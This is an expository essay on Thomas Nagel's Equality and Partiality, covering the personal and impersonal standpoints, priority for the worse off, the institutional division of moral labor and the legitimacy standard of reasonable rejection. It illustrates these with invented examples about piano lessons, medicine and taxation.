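# Nagel's Two Standpoints and the Institutional Solution to the Problem of Partiality

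## The personal and the impersonal standpoint

Thomas Nagel (born 1937) is an American philosopher who has written on consciousness, ethics and political theory. His *Equality and Partiality* (1991) addresses a problem found in both ordinary life and politics. People care more about themselves, their families and their friends than about strangers, and most think this is proper. Most also accept, on reflection, that no human life is worth more than any other. It is hard to live by both convictions or to design a society that respects both. Nagel hopes that political institutions could do much of what impartiality requires and leave individuals freer to live their own lives, but he doubts that anyone yet knows how to build institutions that no one living under them could reasonably reject.

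*Equality and Partiality* begins with a claim about individuals and turns to the state later. In a review of the book, Daniel A. Cohen (1993) compares this approach with Plato's, in which justice in a city mirrors justice in a person, and both consist of a suitable division of labor among motives. Nagel is concerned with motives that come from two standpoints, and he thinks every person can occupy both.

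### Two standpoints and two kinds of reason

The personal standpoint is the view a person takes from within their own life, where their interests, projects and attachments have special weight. The impersonal standpoint is the view they take when they set aside which individual they are. Nagel argues that everyone's life matters equally from this standpoint.

The impersonal standpoint requires only a modest abstraction. As Nagel explains in *Eine Abhandlung über Gleichheit und Parteilichkeit* (2016), the German edition of the 1991 book, a physicist seeking an objective account of nature has to leave out even the fact of being human, whereas a person thinking ethically has to leave out only who they are. They still consider the wishes, fears and loyalties of everyone concerned, including their own, but set aside the fact that one of these people is them. They also remain aware of who they are,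 unlike the people whom Nagel's teacher John Rawls imagines in the "original position", who choose principles without knowing their own place in society.

Partiality is special concern for oneself or for people to whom one stands in a special relationship. Impartiality is giving equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. Nagel draws a matching distinction among reasons, using terms borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent-neutral reason holds for anyone. If something would relieve suffering, anyone has a reason to want it to happen. An agent-relative reason holds for one person because of that person's relation to the thing. If something would benefit my child, I have a reason to do it that a passer-by does not have. Sedivy (2009), in *Nagel*, quotes the definition in Nagel's 1991 book, on which agent-relative reasons still come from universal principles, so they are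 not private or arbitrary. For example, "Parents have reason to look after their own children" is one principle for everybody, though it gives different parents reasons to look after different children.

In an example that is not Nagel's, a parent can afford either a year of piano lessons for their daughter or a course of medicine for a stranger who is ill, in pain and unable to pay, but not both. The reason to buy the medicine looks agent-neutral because it depends only on the stranger's condition, while the reason to buy the lessons looks agent-relative because it depends largely on whose daughter she is.

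### Why everyone's life matters equally

Nagel's argument begins from the parent's personal standpoint. The parent cares about the daughter's lessons and health, and about their own aches and worries, without needing a theory to do so. The parent can then set aside which person they are and see the same scene as a set of people, each with a life to lead.

The argument depends on what the parent, now looking on from outside, thinks of the things they valued a moment ago. Nagel thinks almost nobody can keep believing that the most important of these things don't matter, or matter only "to" the person who happens to want them. If the daughter were ill, a parent who believed this would have to judge that it makes no difference whether she gets treatment, except to people who happen to be attached to her. Nagel shows how odd this is with the example of a headache. On this view, I have a reason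 to take an aspirin, but there is no reason for me to have one. If that is too strange to believe, then some of what I value matters impersonally, and others have a reason to take account of it.

Finally, nothing singles me out from the impersonal standpoint, because I have set aside the only fact that did. I must therefore concede about a stranger's pain or illness whatever I concede about my own or my daughter's. If we matter, everyone matters to the same degree. As G. A. Cohen puts it in *Mind the gap* (1992), when I look at things impersonally, I realize that my life is no more important than anyone else's.

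Critics have attacked the middle step of this argument. Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, grants that each person's pain is equally awful but denies that anything follows for other people. If my neighbor's pain is awful for him and mine is awful for me, each of us has a reason to relieve our own pain, but Nagel needs a further ground for saying that the awfulness is agent-neutral. Carlson is right that there is a logical gap, and Nagel does not claim otherwise. He says that someone who denied all impersonal value would be unreasonable but not inconsistent. His defense concerns the burden of proof. A burned man in a hospital bed wants his pain to stop because it is bad, not because of some project of his own, and he does not have to decide to want this. Since his aims and character played no part in that judgment, Nagel sees no ground for confining it to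 him. This appeal to what people find believable is strong, but a determined egoist can still decline it.

Nagel's conclusion also does not extend to everything people want. His example is the ambition to become a first-rate pianist, which may give the pianist as strong a reason to practice as there is to cure a headache, but gives other people little reason to care. Very roughly, he says, desires that come over us, such as the desire for pain to stop, support agent-neutral reasons, while the value of aims we adopt depends on the life in which we adopted them. In *The Justification of Equality* (1978), Nagel cites a related point from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A man may be willing to go hungry to build a monument to his god, but he has a weaker claim on others for help with the monument than for help getting enough to eat.

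Besides pleasure and pain, everyone has reason to care about a person's access to certain general goods: health, food, physical comfort, life itself, and the freedom and means to lead a life at all. So from the impersonal standpoint, the daughter's chance of some education counts, her pleasure in playing counts a little, and her having these particular lessons from this teacher hardly counts. The stranger's medicine counts a great deal. Nagel accepts that this can be demanding. He thinks that if you and a stranger are both hurt, and the stranger's pain is much worse, you should give the stranger your only dose of painkiller.

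### Priority for the worse off

In the 1978 essay Nagel points out that three rival theories all treat people as equals, so the claim that everyone matters equally does not settle who should get what. Utilitarians count each person's interests once and choose the largest total. Defenders of individual rights give each person the same veto over certain kinds of treatment. Egalitarians meet the most urgent needs first. It takes a further argument to show why the impersonal standpoint favors the egalitarian approach.

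On Nagel's account, concern for others begins with concern for one person, ourselves, seen from outside. We then extend the same concern to every other person. Because the extended concern keeps the form of the original, we have a separate concern for each individual, and individual claims do not "go into a big hopper with all the others". To decide among these claims, we have to compare them two at a time, one person's with another's, a method called pairwise comparison.

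Pairwise comparison differs sharply from adding up benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the money could either pay for lessons for thirty children, giving each 2 units of well-being, or buy the medicine, giving the sick stranger 20. Addition favors the lessons by 60 to 20. Pairwise comparison favors the stranger, who has a stronger claim than each child. Going without lessons is less bad for each child than going without the medicine is for the stranger, and no one person bears the children's combined loss. Nagel's general rule is to choose the option that is least unacceptable to the person to whom it is most unacceptable. If *u(i, x)* is how unacceptable option *x* is to person *i*, the rule selects the *x* with the lowest maximum value of *u* across all persons.

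Nagel gives the example of a family with two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. The parents can move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a pleasant suburb, where the first would thrive. Nagel stipulates that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. He still thinks helping the disabled child is more urgent, because that child is worse off, and that it would be just as urgent if the family had a third child who was also healthy. Other considerations may outweigh this urgency.

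The example relies on both pairwise comparison and priority for the worse off, which are easy to confuse. Comparing people one at a time explains why the third child makes no difference. It does not explain why the disabled child comes first, since a pairwise comparison of gains would favor the healthy child, who stands to gain more. That priority comes from Nagel's measure of unacceptability, which takes into account how badly a person's life goes as well as how much they stand to gain or lose. Someone could share his separate concern for each individual and still use a different measure.

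By 1991 he had given further support for his choice. In a passage Sedivy quotes, he says that when we imagine other people's positions, we should think about the outcome "as if each of their lives were our only life". We should not merge all their experiences into one or choose as though we had an equal chance of being any of them. Imagining an equal chance would invite us to accept a small risk of the stranger's illness for a large chance of piano lessons. Someone who imagines the stranger's life as their only one cannot offset the illness in that way. Nagel compares whole lives and their prospects, which differ greatly from birth in unequal societies, so the priority for the worse off applies at every level, not only to the very poor. A given sum usually does more good for a person who has less, but Nagel thinks impartiality favors that person even when the money would do no more good for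 them.

Nagel never held that the rule alone should decide how benefits are distributed. In 1978 he wrote that large improvements for people somewhat better off can be more urgent than tiny ones for people at the bottom. He also could not believe that numbers never count, for instance when the choice is between helping many people who are struggling to subsist and helping a few who are even poorer. He concluded that total benefit is a legitimate consideration alongside urgency.

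### A conflict inside each person

Nagel thinks a person can see more from the impersonal standpoint than everyone's equal importance and the priority of the worse off. If those were all a person could see, the medicine would be the morally better choice, and a parent who chose the lessons out of love would be showing weakness. The only question would be how much of that weakness to forgive. Nagel therefore rejects this description of the parent's choice.

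The parent who sets aside their own identity still sees people with lives of their own rather than interchangeable patients. Those people have attachments that matter to them as the daughter matters to the parent, and taking them seriously means taking this into account. In the passage that Daniel Cohen quotes, Nagel says that the impersonal standpoint restrains each person's attachment to their own concerns through recognition of both the equal importance of what happens to everyone and "the special importance for each person of his own point of view". The second recognition applies to everyone, including both the stranger, who may also have a daughter, and the parent. A completely detached observer can therefore agree that a parent has reason to favor their own child.

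This changes the question that the parent has to answer. Sedivy reports that in the 1991 book Nagel distinguishes the question of what we could all agree would be best, impersonally considered, from the question of what we could all agree that we should *do*, given that our motives are not purely impersonal. The medicine may be the answer to the first question but not to the second.

The parent who pays for the lessons is spending money on someone else, for a reason that an impartial observer can endorse, so the conflict is not between selfishness and morality. A parent may feel that buying the medicine lets the daughter down, or that buying the lessons lets the stranger down, and neither feeling is a mistake. For this reason Nagel locates the central problem of political philosophy inside the individual. Rem Edwards observes in a review of *Equality and Partiality* (1994) that Nagel treats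 reconciling the collectivity with the individual as a question of each person's relation to himself or herself. Nagel adds that without the impersonal standpoint there would be no ethics, only collisions, compromises and occasional agreement among personal points of view.

Nagel thinks the personal and impersonal standpoints conflict because both bear on the same decision. Someone who tries to keep them apart, thinking as a parent at home and as a citizen at the polling station, still has only one sum of money to spend. G. A. Cohen contrasts Nagel on this point with the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that many philosophical dilemmas dissolve once we see that two accounts of the same matter answer different questions.

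The philosopher Samuel Scheffler denies that the tension is so deep. He holds that extra concern for one's own child is part of valuing that relationship, rather than a bias that departs from a default of equal concern, and that the duties of a good parent or friend belong to morality. Nagel's review of Scheffler's *One Life to Lead* in the London Review of Books (2026) is largely sympathetic, but he wishes Scheffler had said more about what form of impartiality is compatible with such attachments, and how far it extends. This is a fair request, because Scheffler accepts that fairness and equal treatment set some limits on what people may do for those they love. The parent may buy the lessons with a clear conscience if those limits are loose, but if they are tight, the conflict Nagel describes reappears within morality.

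### From *The Possibility of Altruism* to the Locke Lectures

Nagel's earlier work left less room for the personal standpoint. His first book, *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), grew out of a doctoral thesis that Rawls supervised. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Reflections of a Moral Realist*, it sets out to prove by logic that other people's lives should concern us no less than our own, and that anyone who cares less about them fails to recognize themselves as one person among others. In *Nagel's Internalism*, Adrian Piper sets out the supporting thesis that a genuine value gives everyone a reason to promote it, for one another as well as for themselves. The only acceptable reasons are therefore what Nagel then called "objective" ones, which are close to what he later called agent-neutral reasons. On this view, the parent's reason to pay for the lessons is good only if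 everybody has a reason to want the daughter to have them.

Nagel had given this up by the time of *The Justification of Equality*. He still derives moral reasons there from the need for some harmony between how we see ourselves from inside and from outside. But he now says that personal concerns remain alongside impersonal ones, without being replaced or absorbed by them, and a footnote marks this as a departure from the earlier book.

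In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel made the division between the two standpoints into a general account of philosophical problems, from the nature of mind to free will and ethics. In ethics it led him to several kinds of agent-relative reason. Reasons of autonomy come from a person's own projects and limit what morality can require of them. Deontological reasons, such as the reason not to torture someone, limit what a person may do even for a good result. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Nagel was less confident about a third kind, reasons of obligation toward people close to us. He left open the possibility that a purely agent-neutral theory could accommodate them. The standard example of partiality, a parent's reason to put a daughter first, belongs mainly to this third kind, where his classification is least firm. He was not hesitant about the larger division,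 and Sedivy quotes his judgment that the duality of perspectives goes too deep for us reasonably to hope to overcome it.

*Equality and Partiality* (1991) applies the division to politics. Nagel says in the preface that he wrote the book between 1987 and 1990 and presented most of it as the John Locke Lectures at Oxford in 1990, while meeting weekly with G. A. Cohen, Ronald Dworkin, Parfit, Scanlon and Scheffler to discuss work in progress. He keeps the two standpoints from *The View from Nowhere* (1986) and adds the idea that a society's institutions might change how the two fit together within each of its members.

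### Thomas's objection

The philosopher Alan Thomas thinks Nagel created part of his own difficulty. Nagel ends the 1991 book close to the view that existing welfare states are about the best workable compromise, and he leaves unresolved a deep incoherence between the demands of morality and those of egalitarian politics. Thomas attributes this pessimism to Nagel's assumption that there are two classes of value, one for each standpoint.

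Thomas's objection concerns the parent's step back from a more particular conception of the world to a less particular one. If values are real, as Nagel believes, it is hard to see how this step alone could *add* any. The wider view might show how the lessons and the medicine relate to each other, as a map shows how two streets relate, but drawing a map does not build new streets. Nagel might answer that the wider view shows which values were intrinsic, or good in themselves, all along. Thomas thinks this answer would reduce the personal standpoint to a source of mere appearances, whereas Nagel holds that it is a genuine view of value, which we expand rather than renounce.

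Nagel's account of what it means for values to be real gives him a good reply to the charge of adding values. In the passages that Sedivy quotes from *The View from Nowhere*, he denies that values are extra properties of things in the world. He holds that they are real in the sense that there are truths about what we and others should do and want, and that we can discover these truths by correcting our first impressions. On that account, the parent's step backward creates no values, because the stranger's pain gave the parent a reason before the parent thought about it, just as a distant street exists before anyone maps it.

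The second charge is harder to meet. Pain causes little trouble, since it seems simply bad to the person who has it and still seems bad from outside. But the parent, from inside, thinks that the lessons matter because the daughter matters. From outside, Nagel allows the lessons little value of their own and says only that the parent has a reason to provide them. He would insist that this renounces nothing, because we can recognize a reason as real, and not an illusion, without sharing it. But this reply depends on his rough sorting of desires into those that come over us and those we adopt, and a parent's love fits neither group well. It is not a sensation like a burn, and few parents chose it as they might choose to take up the piano.

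Thomas would replace the two classes with a single personal outlook that grows. Through civic virtue, a citizen comes to acknowledge the demands of others in the same political community, and equality becomes an ideal within a distinct political morality. The parent would then see the stranger's illness as the basis of a fellow citizen's claim. This view removes the suspicion that two incompatible kinds of value conflict in the parent, and it gives some reason to expect that education and shared institutions could reduce the strain. But it also makes the claim depend on membership in the community, so helping a stranger in another country would need some other justification, whereas Nagel's reasoning applies to anyone who can suffer. A parent who accepts Thomas's view also still has to decide how much of the money should go to a fellow citizen's illness rather than a daughter's lessons.

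## How institutions are meant to settle the conflict

The choice between a daughter's piano lessons and a stranger's medicine is hard partly because the stranger depends on one household. If a tax-funded health service treated the stranger, the parent could pay a share of the taxes and spend what was left on the lessons. Nagel generalizes this case, proposing that institutions carry out most of what impartiality requires while individuals, within the rules, pursue the partial aims that fill most of their lives. He calls this a moral division of labor.

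### The arrangement

In *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, a late-1970s essay on the conduct of officials, Nagel already described "a moral division of labor between the individual and society". Public institutions act with impersonal benevolence, and against that background people may acceptably live as individualists in private. Even then, he asked whether public benevolence and private individualism would prove compatible, or whether the tension between them would make the ideal unstable.

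In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel wrote that an important task of politics is to arrange the world so that everyone can live a good life without doing wrong or benefiting unfairly from other people's misfortunes. *Morality—and the State*, an essay responding to the book, quotes his description of institutions that meet "the great bulk of impersonal claims" and leave people free to attend to their own lives and to "values that could not be impersonally acknowledged". A parent's wish for particular lessons from a particular teacher is one such value. Because the institutions meet only the "great bulk" of impersonal claims, some are left for individuals to meet. For example, a taxpayer may still have to help someone who collapses in the street.

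*Equality and Partiality* (1991) applies the idea to people who occupy both standpoints. The impersonal standpoint gives them reason to want institutions that treat everyone's life as equally important, and to help pay for them, while the personal standpoint gives them reason to want a limit on what they pay and room for their own projects. As Daniel Cohen summarizes the proposal, institutions allocate resources as impartiality requires but leave enough "private differentiation" for people to pursue personal interests. In *Options*, a later chapter, Nagel (1991) says that impartiality and egalitarianism would apply to the social structure and not to private life. He expects individuals to spend their energy and money on their own happiness and their families.

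The institutions would tax, provide services, protect rights and open up opportunities. Edwards reports that Nagel's nearest workable version combines a high social minimum, meaning healthy, comfortable and decent conditions of life for everyone, with fair equality of opportunity and basic rights that protect the personal standpoint. Without such rights, a state could pursue impartial aims by telling a parent how to bring up their daughter. Nagel also accepts heavy taxes on inheritance and gifts, as G. A. Cohen notes in the London Review of Books.

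Private freedom is therefore part of what institutions should provide, not just whatever the state leaves over. In the essay on officials, Nagel counts the opportunity to lead one's own life, free of constant demands to promote the general good, among the results by which we should judge a society's institutions. A state that cured every patient by taking all of every household's spare money would do badly by that standard.

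Whether people must be impartial depends on the role they are acting in, which can change within a day. A parent who works for the health service may buy piano lessons for a daughter but may not, as an official, move the girl up the waiting list. Nagel holds that public officials have no right to favor any of the individuals they deal with. The arrangement also needs people to support it as voters and taxpayers, which is a separate difficulty.

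### One donor and a thousand taxpayers

Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of the daughter's lessons costs $1,200, and so does the medicine for one patient. The parent lives in a town of 1,000 similar households, where 100 people need the medicine and cannot pay for it. If the parent gives alone, one patient recovers and the daughter loses a year of lessons. If the town instead raises the $1,200 through a tax on the 1,000 households, each pays $1.20, the same patient recovers, and the daughter keeps her lessons.

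The total cost in money is the same either way, but the largest loss to any one household falls from $1,200 to $1.20. This matters a great deal to Nagel, who compares people's losses one at a time, but it would matter much less to someone who added up welfare. If each household has an income of $60,000, and welfare rises with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, one loss of $1,200 lowers total welfare by about 0.0202. A thousand losses of $1.20 lower it by about 0.0200, so spreading the cost helps mainly by reducing what any one person has to bear.

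A tax can also achieve what no single donor could. Treating all 100 patients costs $120,000, or two years' income for the parent. Split among 1,000 households, that is $120 each, which leaves the parent $1,080 of the money for lessons. Even if a fifth of the revenue went to administration, the tax would be only $150 per household.

A voluntary collection could in principle raise the same amount, but nobody would know in advance how many others would give. If contributors split the $120,000 equally, each would pay $120 if every household joined and $240 if half did. If only 100 joined, each would pay $1,200 and would again have to give up the lessons. Someone who would gladly pay $120 may hold back for fear of having to pay ten times as much, or of paying $120 into a fund that falls far short. Other households have the same worry, and a compulsory tax removes it for all of them.

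Separate donors also find it hard to coordinate. Several may pay for the same well-known patient while another gets nothing. Miklosi (2016), reconstructing Nagel's later work in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, makes the more general point that people often cannot work out the combined effect of their separate acts. He suggests that a group can be responsible for its overall results only if it has some central way of making and enforcing decisions. In the town, a health service with a list of patients can find out who has gone without treatment, and voters can hold someone responsible for it.

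Nagel mentions fairness and efficiency only briefly, then gives a less obvious reason for preferring taxation to charity. Charity disturbs the relations between individuals because it depends on the will of a particular donor. The patient's recovery depends on whether the parent says yes, and the parent has to say yes or no to the patient. An automatic tax puts neither of them in that position.

The tax also relieves the parent of an endless calculation. After giving $1,200 to one patient, a lone donor still has 99 others to consider, who will still need help at the next birthday or holiday. With the tax, the town decides in advance how much each household owes. The parent still has to judge, as a citizen, whether the town has set the right tax, but does not have to weigh the daughter against the patients with every purchase.

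These advantages depend on a low tax, which is possible here because there are ten households for every patient. With 5,000 patients, full treatment would cost each household $6,000, and the conflict between paying for lessons and paying for medicine would return as a dispute about the tax rate. Institutions can divide the cost of impartial aid, but they cannot keep each share small when needs are very large relative to the means of those who pay.

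### Why the state may do what a neighbor may not

The example assumes that the town may make people pay, which no individual may do, however good the cause. Nagel imagines someone with an income of $2,000 a year taking the wallet of someone with an income of $100,000 at gunpoint, which is robbery. But he thinks the government may legitimately tax the richer person by withholding part of their salary, under threat of prison, and give some of it to the poorer person as food stamps or free health care.

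Nagel locates the difference in the institution, which imposes the tax impersonally to achieve certain results, answers to voters at intervals and operates within constitutional rights. He does not base the difference on consent, and calls it "a desperate measure" to say that people consent to a tax because they vote or use public services. He thinks the strongest constraints of individual morality, which forbid torture and massacre, still apply to the state however good the results.

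He also explains that institutions should be more impartial than people because they have no private lives. In a footnote he asks whether a giant with immense power over millions of ordinary people would have to act mainly on impersonal grounds. He doubts it, since the giant would probably have his own life to lead. A state has power on that scale but no such life to protect. An institution such as a tax office therefore has no equivalent of the daughter the parent can reasonably point to when asked for the whole $1,200.

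Nagel denies that we must build up the morality of public institutions from the rights and duties of private people. He thinks private and public morality may both come from the same general constraints, which have different results when we apply them to persons and to institutions. A libertarian who objects that a thousand individuals acting together cannot acquire a right to take someone's money if no individual has it is assuming the view Nagel denies. He says we cannot break a system of redistributive taxation down into individual acts that each satisfy private morality.

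Someone who believes in strong natural property rights has no reason to accept this starting point. In a later essay, *Rawls and Liberalism*, Nagel sets out Rawls's opposing view that what people are entitled to keep depends on the rules of a just economic system, including its tax rules, so property rights follow from the justice of the system. Nagel admits that most people who call themselves liberals would not go that far. Many think that people deserve some of what they earn regardless of the rules. This weaker belief is compatible with a tax of $120, though perhaps not with all the redistribution Nagel favors.

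### The condition on private freedom

The parent's freedom to buy the lessons depends on how society shares out negative responsibility, which is responsibility for what one allows to happen as well as for what one does. Most people think they have little of it. They would hold the parent fully responsible for poisoning a stranger but much less responsible, if at all, for each illness that the price of the lessons could have cured. In *Problems of Convergence*, Nagel (1991) argues that rules of individual conduct may limit negative responsibility this strictly only if society has an acceptable framework for sharing it out.

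A rule might tell people to harm nobody, pay their taxes, help in an emergency and spend the rest of their money as they like. In a town with a good health service, a poor patient has little reason to object to this rule. In a town without one, the rule lets every household with money to spare turn the patient away, and nobody else has the job of helping, so the patient could reasonably reject it. A parent who buys piano lessons does the same thing in both towns, but has a much better justification in the first.

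If individuals are to have so little negative responsibility, society as a whole has to accept a great deal. Daniel Cohen points out that people seldom think of society this way. They may feel that society is responsible when the police arrest an innocent person, but not when the police fail to arrest a dangerous one who then commits a crime. Nagel wants citizens to give up this distinction when they judge the social and economic framework that shapes people's prospects, including income, health and education. Cohen quotes his claim that "every arrangement has to be justified by comparison with every other real possibility." A legislature that declines to fund the medicine therefore owes the patients as full a justification as it would owe taxpayers for funding it.

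Courts have not always seen the state in this way. Cohen cites *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), in which the United States Supreme Court rejected a claim against a social service agency that had failed to protect a child from his father. The Court reasoned that the Constitution's Due Process Clause forbids states to deprive people of life or liberty without due process, but does not oblige them to provide services. Nagel's doctrine concerns what citizens should demand of their institutions, so a ruling on what the Constitution requires does not refute it, though the ruling does show how far the doctrine is from some existing law.

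Nagel's account of Rawls provides the best ground for it. A modern economy is extraordinarily productive because of the state, the law and the conventions of property. Citizens sustain these together, so they share responsibility for the overall pattern of results, including results nobody intended. If a different framework would have produced less undeserved inequality, they have a reason to change theirs.

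When the framework is missing, the condition removes a strict limit on the parent's responsibility but does not set a new one. The parent's own life still counts, so it does not follow that the parent must give everything. The parent might owe $120, which would have been a fair share of the tax, or the full $1,200, or more.

The condition may also be hard for any society to meet. According to Edwards, Nagel considers a political system legitimate if no one living under it could reasonably reject it, and he thinks no system we can now conceive of is fully legitimate. If an "acceptable" framework has to be legitimate in this sense, nobody today is entitled to the full freedom that the division of labor is meant to provide. On a less demanding reading, this freedom comes in degrees, so someone who lives under a decent welfare state has a good deal of it, and someone who lives among untreated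 patients has less.

### Rawls, Scheffler and Murphy

Nagel adapted part of his argument from Rawls, who had shown that a utilitarian could justify a practice whose rules exclude utilitarian reasoning in some circumstances. Philosophers understand the division between institutions and individuals in several ways, and they disagree most about what individuals should do when institutions fail.

Rawls applies his principles of justice primarily to the basic structure, which is a society's main political, social and economic institutions taken as one system. In a passage that Halliday (2013) quotes, he says that principles for institutions "must not be confused with the principles which apply to individuals". Cheng (2020) sets out two reasons that Rawls gives for this focus. The first is that the basic structure deeply influences people's lives and characters. The second is that fair dealing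 between individuals is not enough to keep a society fair. Even if each wage bargain is free and honest, the results accumulate over the years until some people own a great deal and others have to accept whatever terms they can get, which makes new bargains unfair.

Rawls thinks that only institutions can correct this drift and preserve what he calls background justice. When they do, people may pursue their own permissible ends, knowing that the necessary regulation happens elsewhere in the system. In the example of the town, the parent does not have to work out how buying lessons affects the distribution of income, because the tax system corrects for it. Benbaji (2009), in *Distributive Justice and the Moral Division of Labor*, adds that in Rawls's scheme the same people may maximize their earnings in the market but must make social justice their sole concern as citizens designing the tax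 law.

Samuel Scheffler thinks this institutional argument is secondary. He bases the division of labor on two sets of values, those of personal life and those of political morality, neither of which derives from the other. Personal life has what he calls limiting norms, which direct our attention mainly to people we have relationships or dealings with. Within broad limits, these norms allow us to pass up chances to help people who are suffering. Justice and equality have a much wider reach. Egalitarian liberalism, as Scheffler understands it, tries to honor both sets of values by assigning justice and equality to the basic structure. In a symposium with Munoz-Dardé, he insists that this is a strategy for accommodating diverse values and "not an apology for economic self-interest".

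Scheffler's reading can justify the piano lessons, because the parent who buys them is honoring a relationship rather than using a permission to be selfish. But the reading has difficulty with people who want to do more. Cheng imagines someone who pays their taxes and then gives away part of what remains to relieve poverty at home. He argues that, on Scheffler's view, this gift seems to have nothing to do with whether the society is just, even though it serves the same purpose that justice sets for the tax. Cheng finds such a sharp break between the two kinds of value puzzling, and it is, at least where a private gift and a public payment have the same aim and effect.

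Liam Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, holds that the fundamental principles for designing institutions also apply to individual conduct, a view known as monism. G. A. Cohen, also a monist, holds that justice governs the choices people make within institutional rules. Farrelly (2005), in *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*, defines the opposing view, dualism, as the claim that institutional design and personal conduct require two different kinds of principle at the fundamental level.

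Murphy accepts that a division of labor is useful. Institutions usually achieve more than individuals do, at a lower cost to each person, as the tax of $120 shows. But he regards institutions as only a means. The parent has the same ultimate reason to pay the tax, to vote for it and to help a patient directly, and should choose whichever does the most good.

### When institutions fail

Suppose the town abolishes its health service and the parent still has $1,200. Rawls holds that people have a natural duty to support just institutions and to help create them where they do not exist, so on his view the parent should turn to politics. Scheffler's limiting norms do not obviously change when the service closes, and on Cheng's reading the parent may still buy the lessons, though the society has become less just. But Scheffler's view may be less permissive. According to Porter's (2011) review of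 Scheffler's *Equality and Tradition*, people can live by personal values without compromising their commitment to justice only if the basic structure is doing its job properly. If it is not, the parent who simply buys the lessons may have compromised that commitment.

Murphy would ask what the money can achieve. Suppose that $1,200 given to a political campaign has one chance in a thousand of restoring the service, which would treat 100 patients a year for 20 years. The expected benefit is 2,000 patients treated divided by 1,000, or two patients. Spending the money on the medicine helps one patient, so the campaign is the better choice. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the campaign's expected benefit falls to a fifth of a patient, and the parent should buy the medicine.

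This case illustrates Murphy's main objection to separate principles. As Melenovsky explains it in *A Mooring for Ethical Life*, if justice is a virtue only of institutions, we can advance it only through institutions, even in an unjust world where direct action would do more. Murphy and G. A. Cohen both charge that separate principles are incoherent. As Benbaji puts it, if people have a duty to promote just institutions, why do they have no duty to promote what those institutions are for? It would be strange for the parent to have a duty of justice to spend $1,200 on a hopeless campaign but not on a patient who would certainly recover.

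Benbaji replies that absolving people of the duty to promote distributive justice in private life may lead to more of it, much as self-interested behavior can benefit everyone in a well-regulated market. This may be true of a society with working institutions, but Murphy can accept it without changing his theory, because it is a claim about the most effective means to a single end. It also offers little help once the institutions are gone, because a parent who ignores the patients then leaves them with nothing.

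In *Cohen's Egalitarian Ethos*, Hayes (2012) draws on the philosopher David Estlund to give a reason for separate principles for institutions and individuals that does not depend on effectiveness. People have their own moral obligations, such as looking after their children, and these can conflict with equality. Well-off parents who do a great deal for their children may reduce social mobility, but they need not be acting selfishly, since they may be fulfilling an obligation that institutions do not have. Hayes agrees with the monists that the justice of a society depends partly on personal choices, but he denies that just citizens should follow the same principles as just institutions.

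The best reply combines this point with Nagel's early account of public morality, in which he says that neither private nor public morality is ultimate. Both come from a common source, which he thinks is a test of whether something is acceptable from each person's standpoint. The test gives the parent and the state different duties because only the parent has a life to lead. When the service closes, the parent's duties change too, because strict limits on them were acceptable only while the service was there. The parent now has a reason to help patients directly as well as to campaign. But although the town should have treated all 100 patients, it does not follow that the parent must try to.

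This reply answers the charge of incoherence, but only by conceding much of what Murphy wants. The resulting view is hardly dualism by Farrelly's definition, since its principles differ only in application, not at the fundamental level. Nagel and Murphy would still disagree about the parent's starting point. Murphy holds that the parent and the state share one aim, and that the parent's reasons to pursue it do not depend on whether a health service exists. Nagel holds that the value of the parent's own life limits that aim from the beginning, and that the condition of the institutions affects how strict the limit may be.

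Nagel's later work is more vulnerable to Murphy's objection. In *Rawls and Liberalism*, he describes the liberal view as "a division of the moral territory", in which the special demands of justice apply to collectively sustained institutions and not to personal life. As Miklosi reports, he later argued that the demands of socioeconomic justice hold only among people who are subject to the same state. On that view, if the patients live across a border and no authority governs both them and the town, the inequality between them and the parent is not an injustice. They may still have a claim to help because they are ill, but not because the parent has so much more than they do.

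## Whether any arrangement could be acceptable to everyone

A health tax of $120 a household is easy to justify to everyone in the town. But if there are so many patients that the tax has to be $6,000, a household might reasonably object to paying that much, and a patient might reasonably object to anything less. Nagel's first doubt about the moral division of labor is that real societies may be like the second case, with no possible institutions acceptable to everyone.

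### What legitimacy requires

Nagel sets a high standard for legitimacy because states use force. A system is legitimate only if no one living under it could reasonably reject it. *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* (1987, reprinted 2009) describes citizens as competing to put that force behind institutions that the others will also have to live with. Few people can opt out of a tax system they dislike, as they could resign from a chess club.

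The standard requires unanimity but not an actual vote. Nagel wants state power to be "capable of being authorized by each citizen" (quoted by Daniel Cohen). He means reasonable citizens who will, within limits, modify their claims to make a common justification possible, so someone who refuses every tax out of spite does not make the tax system illegitimate.

Citizens judge the principles, institutions and procedures that determine how officials use power, and they don't have to agree with every decision. A voter who loses a dispute over the health budget may still have no reasonable objection to how the town settled it. Daniel Cohen contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who required each person's consent to particular decisions and concluded that no political authority could meet this requirement.

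Nagel takes the idea of reasonable rejection from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's approach to ethics. Scanlon proposed in a 1982 essay that an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. Nagel applies this approach to political systems and assumes that the people judging a system want to find principles on which others with the same aim could agree.

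That shared aim distinguishes the test from a bargain. In a bargain, people who would do well without an agreement can hold out for better terms, so a rich household with private doctors could demand concessions before joining the health service. Under Nagel's test, that advantage gives the household no grounds to object. He also thinks that people who recognize that nobody could reasonably reject a system have a reason to cooperate with it voluntarily, whatever the penalties for disobedience.

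A person may reject a system because it gives their interests too little weight or because it demands too much of them for the sake of others. An untreated patient would naturally make the first complaint and a heavily taxed household the second, but anyone can make either. The patient can also say that staying ill so that other people can keep their money is too much to ask.

### An illustration with two incomes

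An invented example, not Nagel's, shows how the two grounds can rule out every arrangement. A society of two people, with incomes of 100 and 20, must decide how much the richer should transfer to the poorer. Suppose the poorer person may reasonably reject any transfer below 30, because it would give their interests too little weight, and the richer may reasonably reject any above 20, because it would demand too much. No transfer can be both at least 30 and at most 20, so none is acceptable to both.

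| Transfer | Incomes afterwards | Who may reasonably reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 20 | The poorer person |
| 15 | 85 and 35 | The poorer person |
| 25 | 75 and 45 | Both |
| 30 | 70 and 50 | The richer person |
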